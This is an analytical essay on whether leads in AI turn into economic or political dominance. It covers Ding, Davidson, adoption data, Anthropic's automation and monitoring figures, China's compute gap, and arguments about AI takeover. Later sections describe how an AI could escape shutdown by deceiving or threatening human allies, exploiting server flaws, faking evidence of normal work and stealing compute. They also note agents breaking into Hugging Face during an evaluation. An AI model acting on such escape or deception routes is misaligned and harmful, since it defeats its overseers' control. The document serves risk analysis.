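### Ding's case for wide use

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the winners of past contests between great powers were the countries that spread a general-purpose technology through their whole economies, whoever invented it. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere and makes other inventions more valuable. Drezner, Wei and colleagues review his evidence in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2025), and Ding replies to them.

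Ding argues that Britain led the First Industrial Revolution because its large class of mechanics and engineers spread machinery across many trades. In the late nineteenth century Germany made the major discoveries in chemistry, but the United States pulled ahead by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts through its factories. In the 1980s Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics, but American firms in many industries adopted computers faster and more widely, and American productivity surged in the 1990s.

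Ding explains each case by what he calls skill infrastructure, the schools and training that produce many competent engineers as well as a few brilliant ones. In Britain, mechanics' institutes held evening lectures, and in the United States, universities created computer science degrees. Ding concludes that the United States is better placed than China to spread AI through its economy, and that Washington worries too much about advanced inventions leaking to China.

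Ding uses "diffusion" to mean the spread of a technology within a country, which raises that country's deployment, while in Sytsma's model it is mainly the spread of technology from the leader to the follower, which closes the gap between them. Sytsma's income formula can also express the effect Ding describes. If the leader's technology is 1.2 times as good, but the follower gets 1.5 times as much labour from its wider use of AI, the follower is 1.25 times as rich.

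Ding's reviewers Wei and Solingen would like him to specify in advance which institutions spread a technology well, instead of inferring it from the outcome. They also point out that the countries best at spreading technology have not always come to dominate others, and ask whether AI, unlike earlier technologies, might drive its own spread as it replaces workers. If it does, a country could need fewer trained engineers to adopt it, and Ding's main explanation would matter less.

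Kang argues that Japan had too few people to overtake the United States. Ding answers that in the early 1990s Japan's economy reached 71 per cent of the size of the American economy, and its income per person about 85 per cent of the American level. These figures must rest on different conversions of yen into dollars, because a country with half as many people and 85 per cent of the income per person would have an economy only about 43 per cent as large. Japan's challenge therefore looks much weaker on one measure than on the other, which makes it a less clear test of Ding's theory.

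Ding's evidence comes from contests between industrial countries that could copy one another. Richer countries' early leads over poorer ones have lasted much longer. The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) notes that economies had grown at similarly slow rates for centuries until the Industrial Revolution, when the industrialising nations began to grow much faster than the rest. The United States and Germany caught up with Britain within about a century, while Mali fell further behind. China has its own AI companies and chip industry, so it resembles nineteenth-century Germany more than Mali.

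### Davidson's case for outgrowing the world

Tom Davidson goes further than Sytsma. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), he asks whether the country that leads in AI could eventually produce more than 99 per cent of the world's output without attacking anyone.

If two countries both grow at 3 per cent a year, the ratio between their economies never changes. AGI could change this by turning output into labour, since a country could use its income to build more AI workers and robots, which would produce more income. Growth might then speed up as an economy gets larger. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

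Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k·Y₀·t)

Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time, and k is a constant that sets the pace. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so the larger economy always grows faster. Suppose A starts with 60 units and B with 40. When k × t reaches 0.015, A's output is 60/0.1, or 600, and B's is 40/0.4, or 100. At 0.0165, A's output is 6,000 and B's is about 118, so A's share of their combined output has risen from 60 per cent to 98. Soon afterwards the equation gives A infinite output, so it can describe only a limited period.

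Other countries can respond by trading with each other, which in effect makes them one large economy. A country would therefore need more than half of world output before it could outgrow the rest combined. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson notes that Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. A share of a quarter cannot grow eightfold, but if American output rose from a third of the rest of the world's to eight-thirds, its share would be about 73 per cent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

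No country makes everything it needs, and the United States would have great trouble replacing the Dutch machines used to make advanced chips. Davidson replies that if a break in trade cut every country's output to a third, the leader would keep the same share of world output, and that a country whose economy doubled every year would soon recover. But the losses might not be equal, and a leader that depended on more foreign parts than its rivals could lose its majority.

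Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection. Followers can train their own AI on the outputs of the leader's models, steal designs, or take apart a robot they have bought. The leader's companies would also want to sell abroad. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States, so American AI would be most profitable directing production in other countries, such as Germany, and the new robots would then be there too. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks a bloc of allies, or a small group that had seized power, would be most likely to try.

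A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thinks secrets would be easier to keep once AI systems do the research, because no human researchers would be left to leak it or to spy. On this view, even a small country with a long enough head start could outgrow the rest of the world, provided nobody attacked it or imposed a severe embargo.

Davidson also considers whether a lead could become permanent. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's energy, so a country that claimed most of the solar system's resources while it was ahead could keep its advantage even after others had learned everything it knew. He thinks a single company is less likely to succeed than a country. A company with $1 trillion of factories and robots, and nine months before rivals matched its AI, would have to double that stock every month to exceed the roughly $400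 trillion that the rest of the world owns. Davidson estimated one doubling a year for the period just after AGI, though he later came to think faster growth more plausible.

### From income to control

Davidson presents economic growth as a route to Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage but sets aside whether other countries would use force to prevent it. Sytsma states that a decisive economic advantage does not imply that the leader can coerce anyone, and leaves open how it might turn into political or military dominance.

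Income on the scale these models project would help. A country 100 times as rich as a rival with the same population could match the rival's entire annual output by spending 1 per cent of its own. It could buy allies, pay for defences that nobody can afford today, and arm itself far beyond its rival's means.

The United States had an advantage of this size over North Vietnam and still failed to coerce it. By rough estimates, the US economy in the 1960s was well over 100 times as large. But North Vietnam had more at stake, and it had Soviet and Chinese help, which a model with two economies cannot represent. A nuclear-armed rival would be even harder to coerce, because it could threaten terrible damage however poor it became, unless the leader's wealth bought a reliable defence.

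Such a rival would also see the gap coming. In Sytsma's runs, the leader becomes five times as rich as the follower before it becomes 100 times as rich. The follower's position gets worse every year, so it has a reason to use sabotage or force while it still can. The leader would have to get through those years before its income could protect it.

Protecting the lead may also reduce the influence it gives. A country that sells AI to the world can threaten to cut off its customers, but they can learn from what they buy. If it stops selling to prevent copying, it loses that threat, and the countries it has shut out have less reason to do what it wants.

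## Observations of AI in use: capability and results so far

The economic models rest on guesses about how fast AI will raise output, but by late 2026 some of its users' gains had also been measured, and they varied widely. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reports that Claude, an AI model, writes about 90 per cent of the code at Anthropic, the company that makes it. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey of companies in general, only 37 per cent reported that AI had added anything to operating profit.

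Both groups can buy much the same models, so a lack of ability does not explain the difference. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems could reproduce the results of published research about 20 per cent of the time on one benchmark in 2024, and had nearly solved the benchmark 15 months later. One of the company's 2026 models could handle tasks at least 16 hours long, near the limit of what outside testers could measure, and stronger models have followed.

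### Who uses AI, and what they gain

Between 17 and 20 per cent of American businesses were using AI from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). By December 2026 the share was about a quarter, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The rate in mid-2025 was about 9 per cent, but part of the rise since then comes from a change in the survey question. The Census Bureau used to ask about AI in "producing goods or services", and since November 2025 has asked about any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). A bakery that used a chatbot only for job advertisements would count as a user under the new question but probably not under the old one.

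These figures count every firm equally, regardless of size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, finds that 18 per cent of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but those firms employed 32 per cent of workers. Use was much higher in large firms and in industries that depend on specialised knowledge.

Individuals notice the benefits of AI more than their companies do. Eight in ten of McKinsey's respondents said AI had made them more productive, and half said it helped them make better decisions, according to ITPro's *McKinsey says AI is finally paying off for enterprises*. One possible reason for the gap is that someone who finishes a report in half the time may use the rest to write a longer one. The consultancy Accenture found a similar gap and blames companies for installing AI faster than they change their processes. Profit also understates the benefit to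 society, because if all firms become more efficient, they may have to pass the savings on to customers as lower prices.

Companies have become better at predicting whether they will use AI than what it will do for them. In late 2025 just over 20 per cent expected to be using it within six months, and about 21 per cent were, according to TechInformed's account of a study by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. But early adopters' reasons for using AI did not consistently match what later happened in their industries. Similarly, McKinsey found that about twice as many companies had expected AI to shrink their workforce as reported a year later that it had.

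National statistics show no clear acceleration in US productivity growth. Output per hour outside farming was 2.1 per cent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, according to the government's November release. In an earlier release, the Bureau of Labor Statistics put average growth over the current business cycle at 2.2 per cent a year.

A real effect could easily be hidden in those numbers. Suppose that half the workers at AI-using firms save 5 per cent of their time and spend it producing more. If those firms employ 32 per cent of all workers, national output per hour rises by about 0.8 per cent (0.32 × 0.5 × 0.05). Over three years, that adds less than 0.3 percentage points a year to growth, which is similar in size to the 0.2 points by which the bureau had just revised its estimate of average growth.

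### Inside Anthropic

Claude's share of the work at Anthropic has grown much faster. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. The figure was below 1 per cent in February.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a scale of AI involvement that runs from none, through assistance, collaboration and leadership, to full autonomy. AI "leads" when it does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. Claude worked at the collaboration level or above on more than 90 per cent of the work, but did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

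Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, sorted them into categories, and had Claude investigate how staff and AI carried out each kind. A separate copy of Claude then graded the level of automation. Anthropic was using its own product to assess that product, so the grades might be too generous. Counting tasks can also mislead if the few that people still do themselves, such as choosing what to research, matter most. Neither problem easily explains a rise in measured automation from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months, unless the grading became more lenient.

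Making staff more productive does not speed up AI progress by the same factor, because experiments also need computing power. Anthropic estimated that an earlier model, Mythos, had made its employees about four times as productive, and that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a gain roughly ten times as large. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disputes both estimates in its post *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, and guesses that researchers working five times as fast would be enough to double the pace.

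The disagreement greatly affects how much a given gain in productivity would speed up progress. If the pace of progress is proportional to productivity raised to a fixed power, and doubling the pace takes a 40-fold gain in productivity, the power is about 0.19 and a fourfold gain speeds up progress by 30 per cent. If doubling the pace takes only a fivefold gain, the power is about 0.43 and a fourfold gain speeds up progress by about 80 per cent.

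### Why conversion is faster in some places

Software work suits AI unusually well because it is entirely digital and a programmer can often test the result within minutes. Anthropic also writes its own code, owns it and decides whether to use it, so no one outside the company has to agree.

A retailer that wants AI to run its warehouses has to rewrite contracts, retrain staff, install scanners and persuade suppliers to share data. A formula known to computer scientists as Amdahl's law gives the effect of such steps. If AI does a share p of a project s times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

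1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose AI programs ten times as fast as people. A software company that spends 80 per cent of a project's time on programming would finish about 3.6 times as fast, while a retailer that spends 10 per cent of a warehouse project's time on it would finish only 1.1 times as fast. Even infinitely fast programming would raise these figures only to 5 and 1.11. Better AI would help the retailer much more by shortening the other steps than by speeding up programming further.

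Some steps take time no matter how intelligent the AI is. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports the company's view that even an AI that improved itself could not learn what a drug does over decades of use without waiting decades, or hold an election before the constitution allows. Hardware is also slow because someone has to build it, as the Pentagon found with its drones.

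Other steps are needed only because existing organisations have to change how they work. A new company can design its warehouses around AI from the start and has no old contracts to rewrite. Anthropic suggests that if AI development became largely automated, a company of 100 people could do the work of an organisation of 100,000. If that happened, conversion could speed up suddenly as new firms replaced old ones, without the old ones having to reorganise.

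The contrast between Anthropic and everyone else has other possible causes. Anthropic's employees know the technology well, believe in it, and can use models that the public cannot buy. A fairer test would compare programmers with warehouse managers inside the same ordinary company. Knowledge-intensive industries use AI at higher rates, which fits the explanation, but they also employ more people who enjoy trying new software.

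### What their lead has bought the AI companies

AI companies have turned their lead into revenue very quickly. The figures in the table come from *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), a report on the prospectus for the company's planned public share sale. A year earlier, Anthropic's quarterly revenue had been $1.4 billion.

| Anthropic in 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
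|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 144% | 47% |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |

Revenue, like the size of China's economy in 1839, is a gross measure, and companies spend much of it on staying in business. Anthropic attributes its third-quarter loss mainly to computing power bought at short notice, which costs far more than capacity under long contracts. It would still have made a profit without $2 billion in charges for matching employees' charitable donations. OpenAI was more dependent on a single supplier in 2025. It took in $13.07 billion and spent $34 billion, close to half of that with Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. It therefore paid Microsoft more than it earned from all its customers.

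Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing power and infrastructure. That is 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. The suppliers gain a long-term hold over the company, but they also come to depend on its success because few other customers could take over contracts of that size. Competition also limits how much Anthropic can earn from its lead. Lower prices and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters.

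Even the most successful AI company is small compared with a state. Anthropic's revenue is running at about $68 billion a year, which the US government collects in about five days. The government can also tax Anthropic, which has to persuade its own customers to pay.

Much of the power Anthropic does have depends on law. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single share that gives a firm owned by the founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters. The share carries that voting power only because courts will enforce the company's charter. Anthropic also could not sell its stock to the public until its registration with the Securities and Exchange Commission took effect.

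The companies have gained political attention. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a coordinated slowdown in the development of the most advanced AI, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* provides internal figures to help the public and governments consider one. By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate such AI, but none had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The companies also face legal risk if they try to agree on a slowdown among themselves. In September, chatbot subscribers sued four of them, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI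 slowdown* (2026).

This is weak evidence about how much influence the companies have, because it is unclear how badly they want a slowdown. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic will not slow down alone and that its core business plan is to have AI build its own successors. The company expects to lose to its rivals if this plan fails. A firm with that plan may put more effort into winning the race than into persuading Congress to slow it.

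### The gap in computing power

Some of these companies' Chinese rivals find chips harder to get than permission or electricity. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to examine one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units, estimated how much heat these could remove, and worked out that the four buildings suited to AI could power 286 megawatts of computing equipment. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate what was inside.

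Researchers estimate that Horinger has computing power in operation equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that is the world's largest. Their 90 per cent range is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000 chips, or about 3 to 12 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity. They expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028.

Energy is abundant there, and the images show that the buildings have replaced villages. But Huawei's main chip has about three-quarters of the performance of an Nvidia H100, while Nvidia's newer chips have two and a half times the H100's performance. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will produce only about 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia, and they expect American export controls to keep it from catching up. This is the situation Clancy and Naugle's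 model describes, in which the scarcest input sets the limit.

The American lead in chips is partly the result of government policy. Nvidia designs the better chip, but governments decide who may buy it and who may buy the machines needed to make comparable ones. A fourteenfold lead at one site also might not make models fourteen times as useful as those of rivals, since rivals can copy the better models.

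### Delayed effects and supervised tools

Figures for profit and productivity lag behind the technology. The profits a company reported in mid-2026 mostly reflected models it had bought and processes it had designed a year or more earlier. Computers had a similar delay, which Ding puts at about a decade. Today's small gains are consistent with large gains later, but also with most of the benefit never arriving.

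People also still use AI mostly as a tool. They choose its goals, pay for its computers and give it access to their accounts, so the figures measure how well owners convert AI's abilities into results. The figures are much weaker evidence about an AI that had to obtain these things for itself. In July 2026, during a security evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They gained access but not lasting control. The independent evaluator METR investigated the incident.

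Supervision is becoming automated. In August an automated monitor at Anthropic checked more than a billion decisions by AI agents before they took effect and blocked about one in 47,000, according to IT之家. A second system looks for problems afterwards, flagging about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks and passing the 50 or so most serious to human reviewers. People therefore read about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, and their control over the AI depends largely on whether the monitors select the right ones.

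## Whether a superhuman AI would face the conversion problem

Monitors of this kind matter most if an AI might pursue goals of its own. People disagree about whether the conversion problem would hold back such an AI if it were also far better than any person at every mental skill that helps in gaining power, from research to persuasion. No such actor has ever existed, so the dispute rests mainly on argument.

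### The case that it would not

Mobilising resources, organising them and choosing a strategy are largely mental tasks, so a much cleverer actor should fail at them less often. Bostrom describes an AI takeover in four phases. First, people build an AI that still depends on them. Second, it becomes good enough at AI research to improve itself and acquires the other skills he lists. Third, it prepares in secret. Fourth, it acts openly, once it is strong enough that resistance no longer matters. Bostrom's AI would solve the conversion problem before starting the contest, whereas the United States entered the Vietnam War without knowing whether it could win.

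Large numbers might make up for a lack of superhuman skill. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, imagines an AI only about as capable as a person working remotely. Training such an AI takes far more computation than running it, so whoever trained it could use the same machines to run a huge number of copies. The number that could run for a year is the computation used in training divided by what one copy uses in a year. If training takes 10³⁰ calculations and each copy needs 10¹⁴ a second, or about 3.15 × 10²¹ a year, about 320 million copies could run. Karnofsky's own estimate is several hundred million, or 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.

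The owner of those machines could still switch them off. Karnofsky therefore expects a hostile population of AIs to look for a "headquarters", property and servers that are safe from shutdown. They might use deception, threats or promises of good treatment later to recruit human allies, who would rent servers under their own names. Or they might exploit security holes in a company's servers and fake evidence that they were still doing their normal work. The AIs would then use the headquarters to earn money, buy more computers and build weapons until governments hesitated to attack it.

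Karnofsky doesn't think lacking bodies would stop AIs from bringing down civilisation. He compares them to a large and growing population of skilled people on another planet who try to do it over the internet. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei similarly defines powerful AI as having every interface available to a person working virtually, including internet access and control of a mouse and keyboard.

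Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), arguing that we can predict a superhuman AI would defeat humanity without knowing how, just as we can predict that a top chess program will beat an amateur without knowing its moves. They tell a story in which an AI escapes, gets money and human helpers, and eventually stops needing people, but they offer it as only one of many possible routes. Amadori and colleagues call the general view the extinction doctrine. Some of its supporters expect a sudden takeover by a system that had seemed cooperative, and others expect people to hand over control gradually.

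The chess comparison leaves out the starting position. Both players begin with the same pieces, but a program with only a king cannot checkmate anyone, however well it plays. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that an AI in the real world can acquire more pieces, but whether it can is the main point in dispute.

### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. This definition is broader than Dahl's, which covers only power over people. Narayanan and Kapoor divide the feared outcome into two steps: capable systems gain power, and people then lose control of them.

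People who worry about superintelligence tend to think that nobody can stop a highly capable AI from gaining power, so they try to give it harmless goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop it from gaining power. They recommend existing engineering methods, such as giving a system access only to what its task requires, monitoring it for unusual behaviour, and installing circuit breakers that stop it automatically. These methods would block an AI at the mobilisation stage, before it had any resources to convert. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, asks whether people would lose power if AI systems gained a great deal of it.

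Narayanan and Kapoor add in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. A bank, for example, doesn't let a program move money just because the program has become smarter. But a smarter program might deceive an employee or find a flaw in the bank's software. The bank might also give it permission. Karnofsky expects companies to connect AI to nearly everything because it is profitable.

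Narayanan and Kapoor expect the market to discourage this, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. That is plausible for systems that fail visibly, but the market offers little protection against the AI in Bostrom's story, which works well while it waits. Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI from their analysis, although armed forces are the organisations most likely to give an AI control of weapons.

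Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people who use AI tools will stay close to the limit of what is possible at many important tasks. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections and other geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, replied that there is no reason evolution on the African savannah would have produced the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability comes from tools and training more than from biology, so better AI makes people more capable too.

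In a study by Hackenburg and colleagues, an AI beat professional canvassers at raising donations, which is evidence against the idea that people are near the limit in persuasion. The result does not refute the prediction, because the gifts were tiny and Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected that people often give to charity voluntarily. Narayanan and Kapoor's reply to Alexander also assumes that the tools are on their users' side. If the AI advising a security team is cooperating with the attacking AI, the team would be safer without the advice.

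### What a clever mind gets from society

Katja Grace doubts that individual intelligence explains much of human power. In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, she compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob is more powerful because he has inherited other people's discoveries and can trade with millions of strangers.

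An AI somewhat cleverer than any person would not invent better weapons than any country has. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. Such an AI would be more likely to sell its labour than to build up a private stock of technology, and the wages would go to its owner.

Grace separates two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that whoever has more control now will tend to have an even larger share of it later. The second is that whoever has more intelligence will end up with more control, even against someone who starts with more of everything else. The case for an AI takeover usually needs the second claim, and Grace knows of no good reason to believe it.

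She also argues that similar reasoning would show that corporations are about to take over the world, since they pursue goals and can do things no individual can. One possible reason they haven't is that they are made up of people, who can refuse orders or report a crime. A company staffed entirely by copies of one AI would lack that safeguard.

Grace and Karnofsky disagree less than they seem to. Grace thinks AI systems are probably better than people at absorbing written knowledge and at coordinating. She also accepts that AIs with the combined ability of a million human civilisations could probably take over. Her doubts are mainly about a few systems slightly above human level, while Karnofsky has hundreds of millions in mind. For both, much depends on how much total thinking AI does and how much of it serves the AI's own goals. If one in a thousand of 300 million copies worked secretly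 on a takeover, that would be 300,000 workers, three times as many as the Manhattan Project had, though they would still need the equivalent of the project's uranium and factories.

### Whether it would try

States often fail because they lack the will to use their resources, and an AI might never attempt a takeover for a similar reason. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) examines mathematical arguments that AI systems would seek power. Thorstad accepts that power helps with many goals, but argues that an agent will not necessarily pursue it, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

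One of the models Thorstad criticises, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares, divides the universe into regions among which an agent can move resources. The agent readily takes resources from any region whose condition does not matter to it. The result is correct, but applying it to people requires first showing that an AI would be indifferent to them. Thorstad also objects that many such arguments assume an AI intelligent enough to defeat humanity from a weak start but unable to understand why it should not.

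An AI could fully understand the moral objection and not care. Joseph Carlsmith argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that agents which plan ahead have reasons to gain power whatever their goals. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and a year later he raised it to more than 10 per cent. He calls the popular comparison with chimpanzees, whose fate depends on a more intelligent species, "suggestive, but far from airtight", partly because people will have a good deal of control over how they build AI, whereas chimpanzees had no say in how humans developed.

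Thorstad's criticisms are about motive and don't settle what a determined AI could achieve. They also offer little reassurance if a government or a criminal orders an AI to seek power.

### Where the comparison with states breaks down

An AI that wanted to take over might sustain that will longer than a state could, because it has no voters and its copies do not desert or grieve over losses. It needs electricity and chips, but it does not have to feed children, pay pensions or station troops to control unrest. Copies of one model may also cooperate more easily than government ministries do, although they are likely to share the same flaws.

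An AI acting for itself may lack the territory, legal standing and recognised authority that even a weak state has. If a human ally keeps money the AI earned, the AI cannot sue, and threatening the ally might expose it. A defeated state usually survives in some form, but an AI that people discover early could lose everything unless a hidden copy escaped.

Historical evidence is also limited because, as the offset strategies illustrated, no state has been far ahead of all its rivals in every mental skill. Even the conquistadors were no cleverer than the Aztecs. The record of strong states losing small wars is therefore weak evidence that a superhuman AI would fail, and no evidence that one would succeed.

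### The upkeep of an AI workforce

Beckley's distinction between gross and net power also applies to AI. The gross output of an AI workforce is the value of all the work its copies do, and its net output is that value minus the costs of computing, coordination, checking and security. An AI working for itself would still have to do some checking, because it could not assume that a more capable successor would share its goals.

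The table uses invented numbers to compare a company's AI workforce with a smaller one that an escaped AI runs on rented computers. The escaped AI earns less per copy because it cannot openly sign contracts, and it spends more on security because it has to hide.

| Per year | Company's AI workforce | Escaped AI |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Earnings per copy | $100,000 | $60,000 |
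| Gross output | $100 billion | $600 million |
| Computing, at $30,000 per copy | $30 billion | $300 million |
| Coordination | $10 billion (10%) | $60 million (10%) |
| Checking | $20 billion (20%) | $30 million (5%) |
| Security | $5 billion (5%) | $150 million (25%) |
| Net output | $35 billion | $60 million |

The company's gross output is about 170 times as large as the escaped AI's, but its net output is almost 600 times as large. The escaped AI's position is also fragile, because its net output would fall to zero if earnings per copy dropped from $60,000 to $50,000. Narayanan and Kapoor give a reason to expect such a drop: the price of a task tends to fall sharply once people have automated it.

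Net output is just as sensitive to improvements. If the escaped AI became twice as productive with the same computers, its gross output would double but its net output would rise sevenfold, to $420 million. Spending its original $60 million on more computing would add 2,000 copies, a growth rate of 20 per cent a year, and at that rate it would take about 25 years to reach a million copies. With $420 million, it could grow by 140 per cent a year and reach a million in a little over five years. Stealing the computing power would also raise net output, to $360 million, for as long as the owners didn't notice.

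A gross measure can therefore greatly understate how much skill matters to an actor that barely covers its costs. But growing a hundredfold would take that actor five years, which is a long time to stay hidden.

### Whether skill can replace materials

Economists use production functions to describe how far one input can replace another. The one below is only an illustration, since nobody has measured its terms for power:

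P = (½·S^ρ + ½·M^ρ)^(1/ρ)

P is power, S is skill, and M is material resources such as computers, factories and weapons. The number ρ sets how easily skill can replace materials. If ρ is 1, power is the average of the two, and enough of one fully makes up for a lack of the other. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes √(S × M), a product like Cline's. If ρ is negative, the scarcer input limits power.

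Suppose the AI's rivals have 10 units of skill and 10 of materials, which gives them a power of 10 whatever ρ is. The AI has only 1 unit of materials.

| AI's skill | Power if ρ = 1 | Power if ρ is close to 0 | Power if ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50.5 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 500.5 | 31.6 | 2.00 |

When ρ is 1, the AI overtakes its rivals with a skill of just over 19, less than twice theirs. When ρ is close to 0, it needs more than ten times their skill. When ρ is −1, its power never exceeds 2. Even with unlimited skill, it would need more than 5 units of materials, half of what its rivals have, to overtake them. Its power would then depend on what materials other people own and whether it could get them.

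The right value of ρ surely depends on the task. Writing software or finding flaws in it depends largely on skill, but occupying a city takes soldiers or robots. Destruction generally needs fewer materials than control does. A biological weapon, which Karnofsky mentions, might take only a small laboratory. But an AI that killed the people who run power stations before it had machines to replace them would soon lose its electricity.

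Both ρ and M can also change. Each automated factory makes skill a better substitute for human physical labor and gives an AI something to take over. Karnofsky in effect expects M to rise as people put AI in charge of more things, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to guard M.

### Opposition to an AI lead

Real governments would react as a rival's AI improved, which the discussion so far has left out. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that no great power would let another build a superintelligence unopposed, because it would endanger everyone if the builder lost control of it and leave rivals at the builder's mercy if the builder kept control. Rivals would therefore try to sabotage the project, first through spying and secret tampering, then through open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, and as a last resort with missiles. Hendrycks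 and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres in March 2026 showed that large data centres are vulnerable, but it is less clear whether governments would attack those of a nuclear-armed rival. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but it did not, and China developed nuclear weapons. Their other precedent, the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium enrichment, did some damage but did not end the programme. Patell and Guest (2026) note in *Demonstrating Restraint* that experts differ widely on how likely a preventive attack is, and they place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end.

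A rival could also wait and rely on retaliation. Patell and Guest point out that an advantage is decisive only once its holder has reduced the harm from a retaliatory strike to a level it can bear. A defence that stopped 99 per cent of 1,000 nuclear warheads would still let ten through. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks that countermeasures could defeat attempts to disarm a nuclear power and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Rendall and colleagues add that unfounded fears of a first strike could still make governments quicker to attack in a crisis.

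An AI acting for itself would be a different kind of target, because it has no cities to threaten and might have no known location. But hiding would limit its size. Cottier and Bye estimate that the world's largest AI site has the computing power of about 1.2 million Nvidia H100 chips. If each copy of the AI needed one H100, a million copies would fill most of that site, which satellites can easily see. Karnofsky suggests that a huge number of AIs could run in a small space, perhaps underground. But Hendrycks and colleagues think that burying a large data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. More efficient software could reduce the space the AIs needed. They could also spread across many sites, though keeping every site secret would be harder.

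Karnofsky gives a different reply to the idea that rival AIs would keep one another in check. He argues that the number of owners would not matter if the AIs of different companies and governments cooperated against people. Such cooperation would require a good deal of agreement between systems that different organisations built and trained, perhaps for opposite purposes. Even AIs that all wanted power might prefer to betray one another and bargain with people.

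### When a state or company holds the AI

Amadori and colleagues find that people who expect AI to lead to dominance and people who expect it to lead to extinction largely agree about how fast and how far AI will advance, but disagree about whether its builders could control it. If the builders could control it, they would face the conversion problem, rather than the AI.

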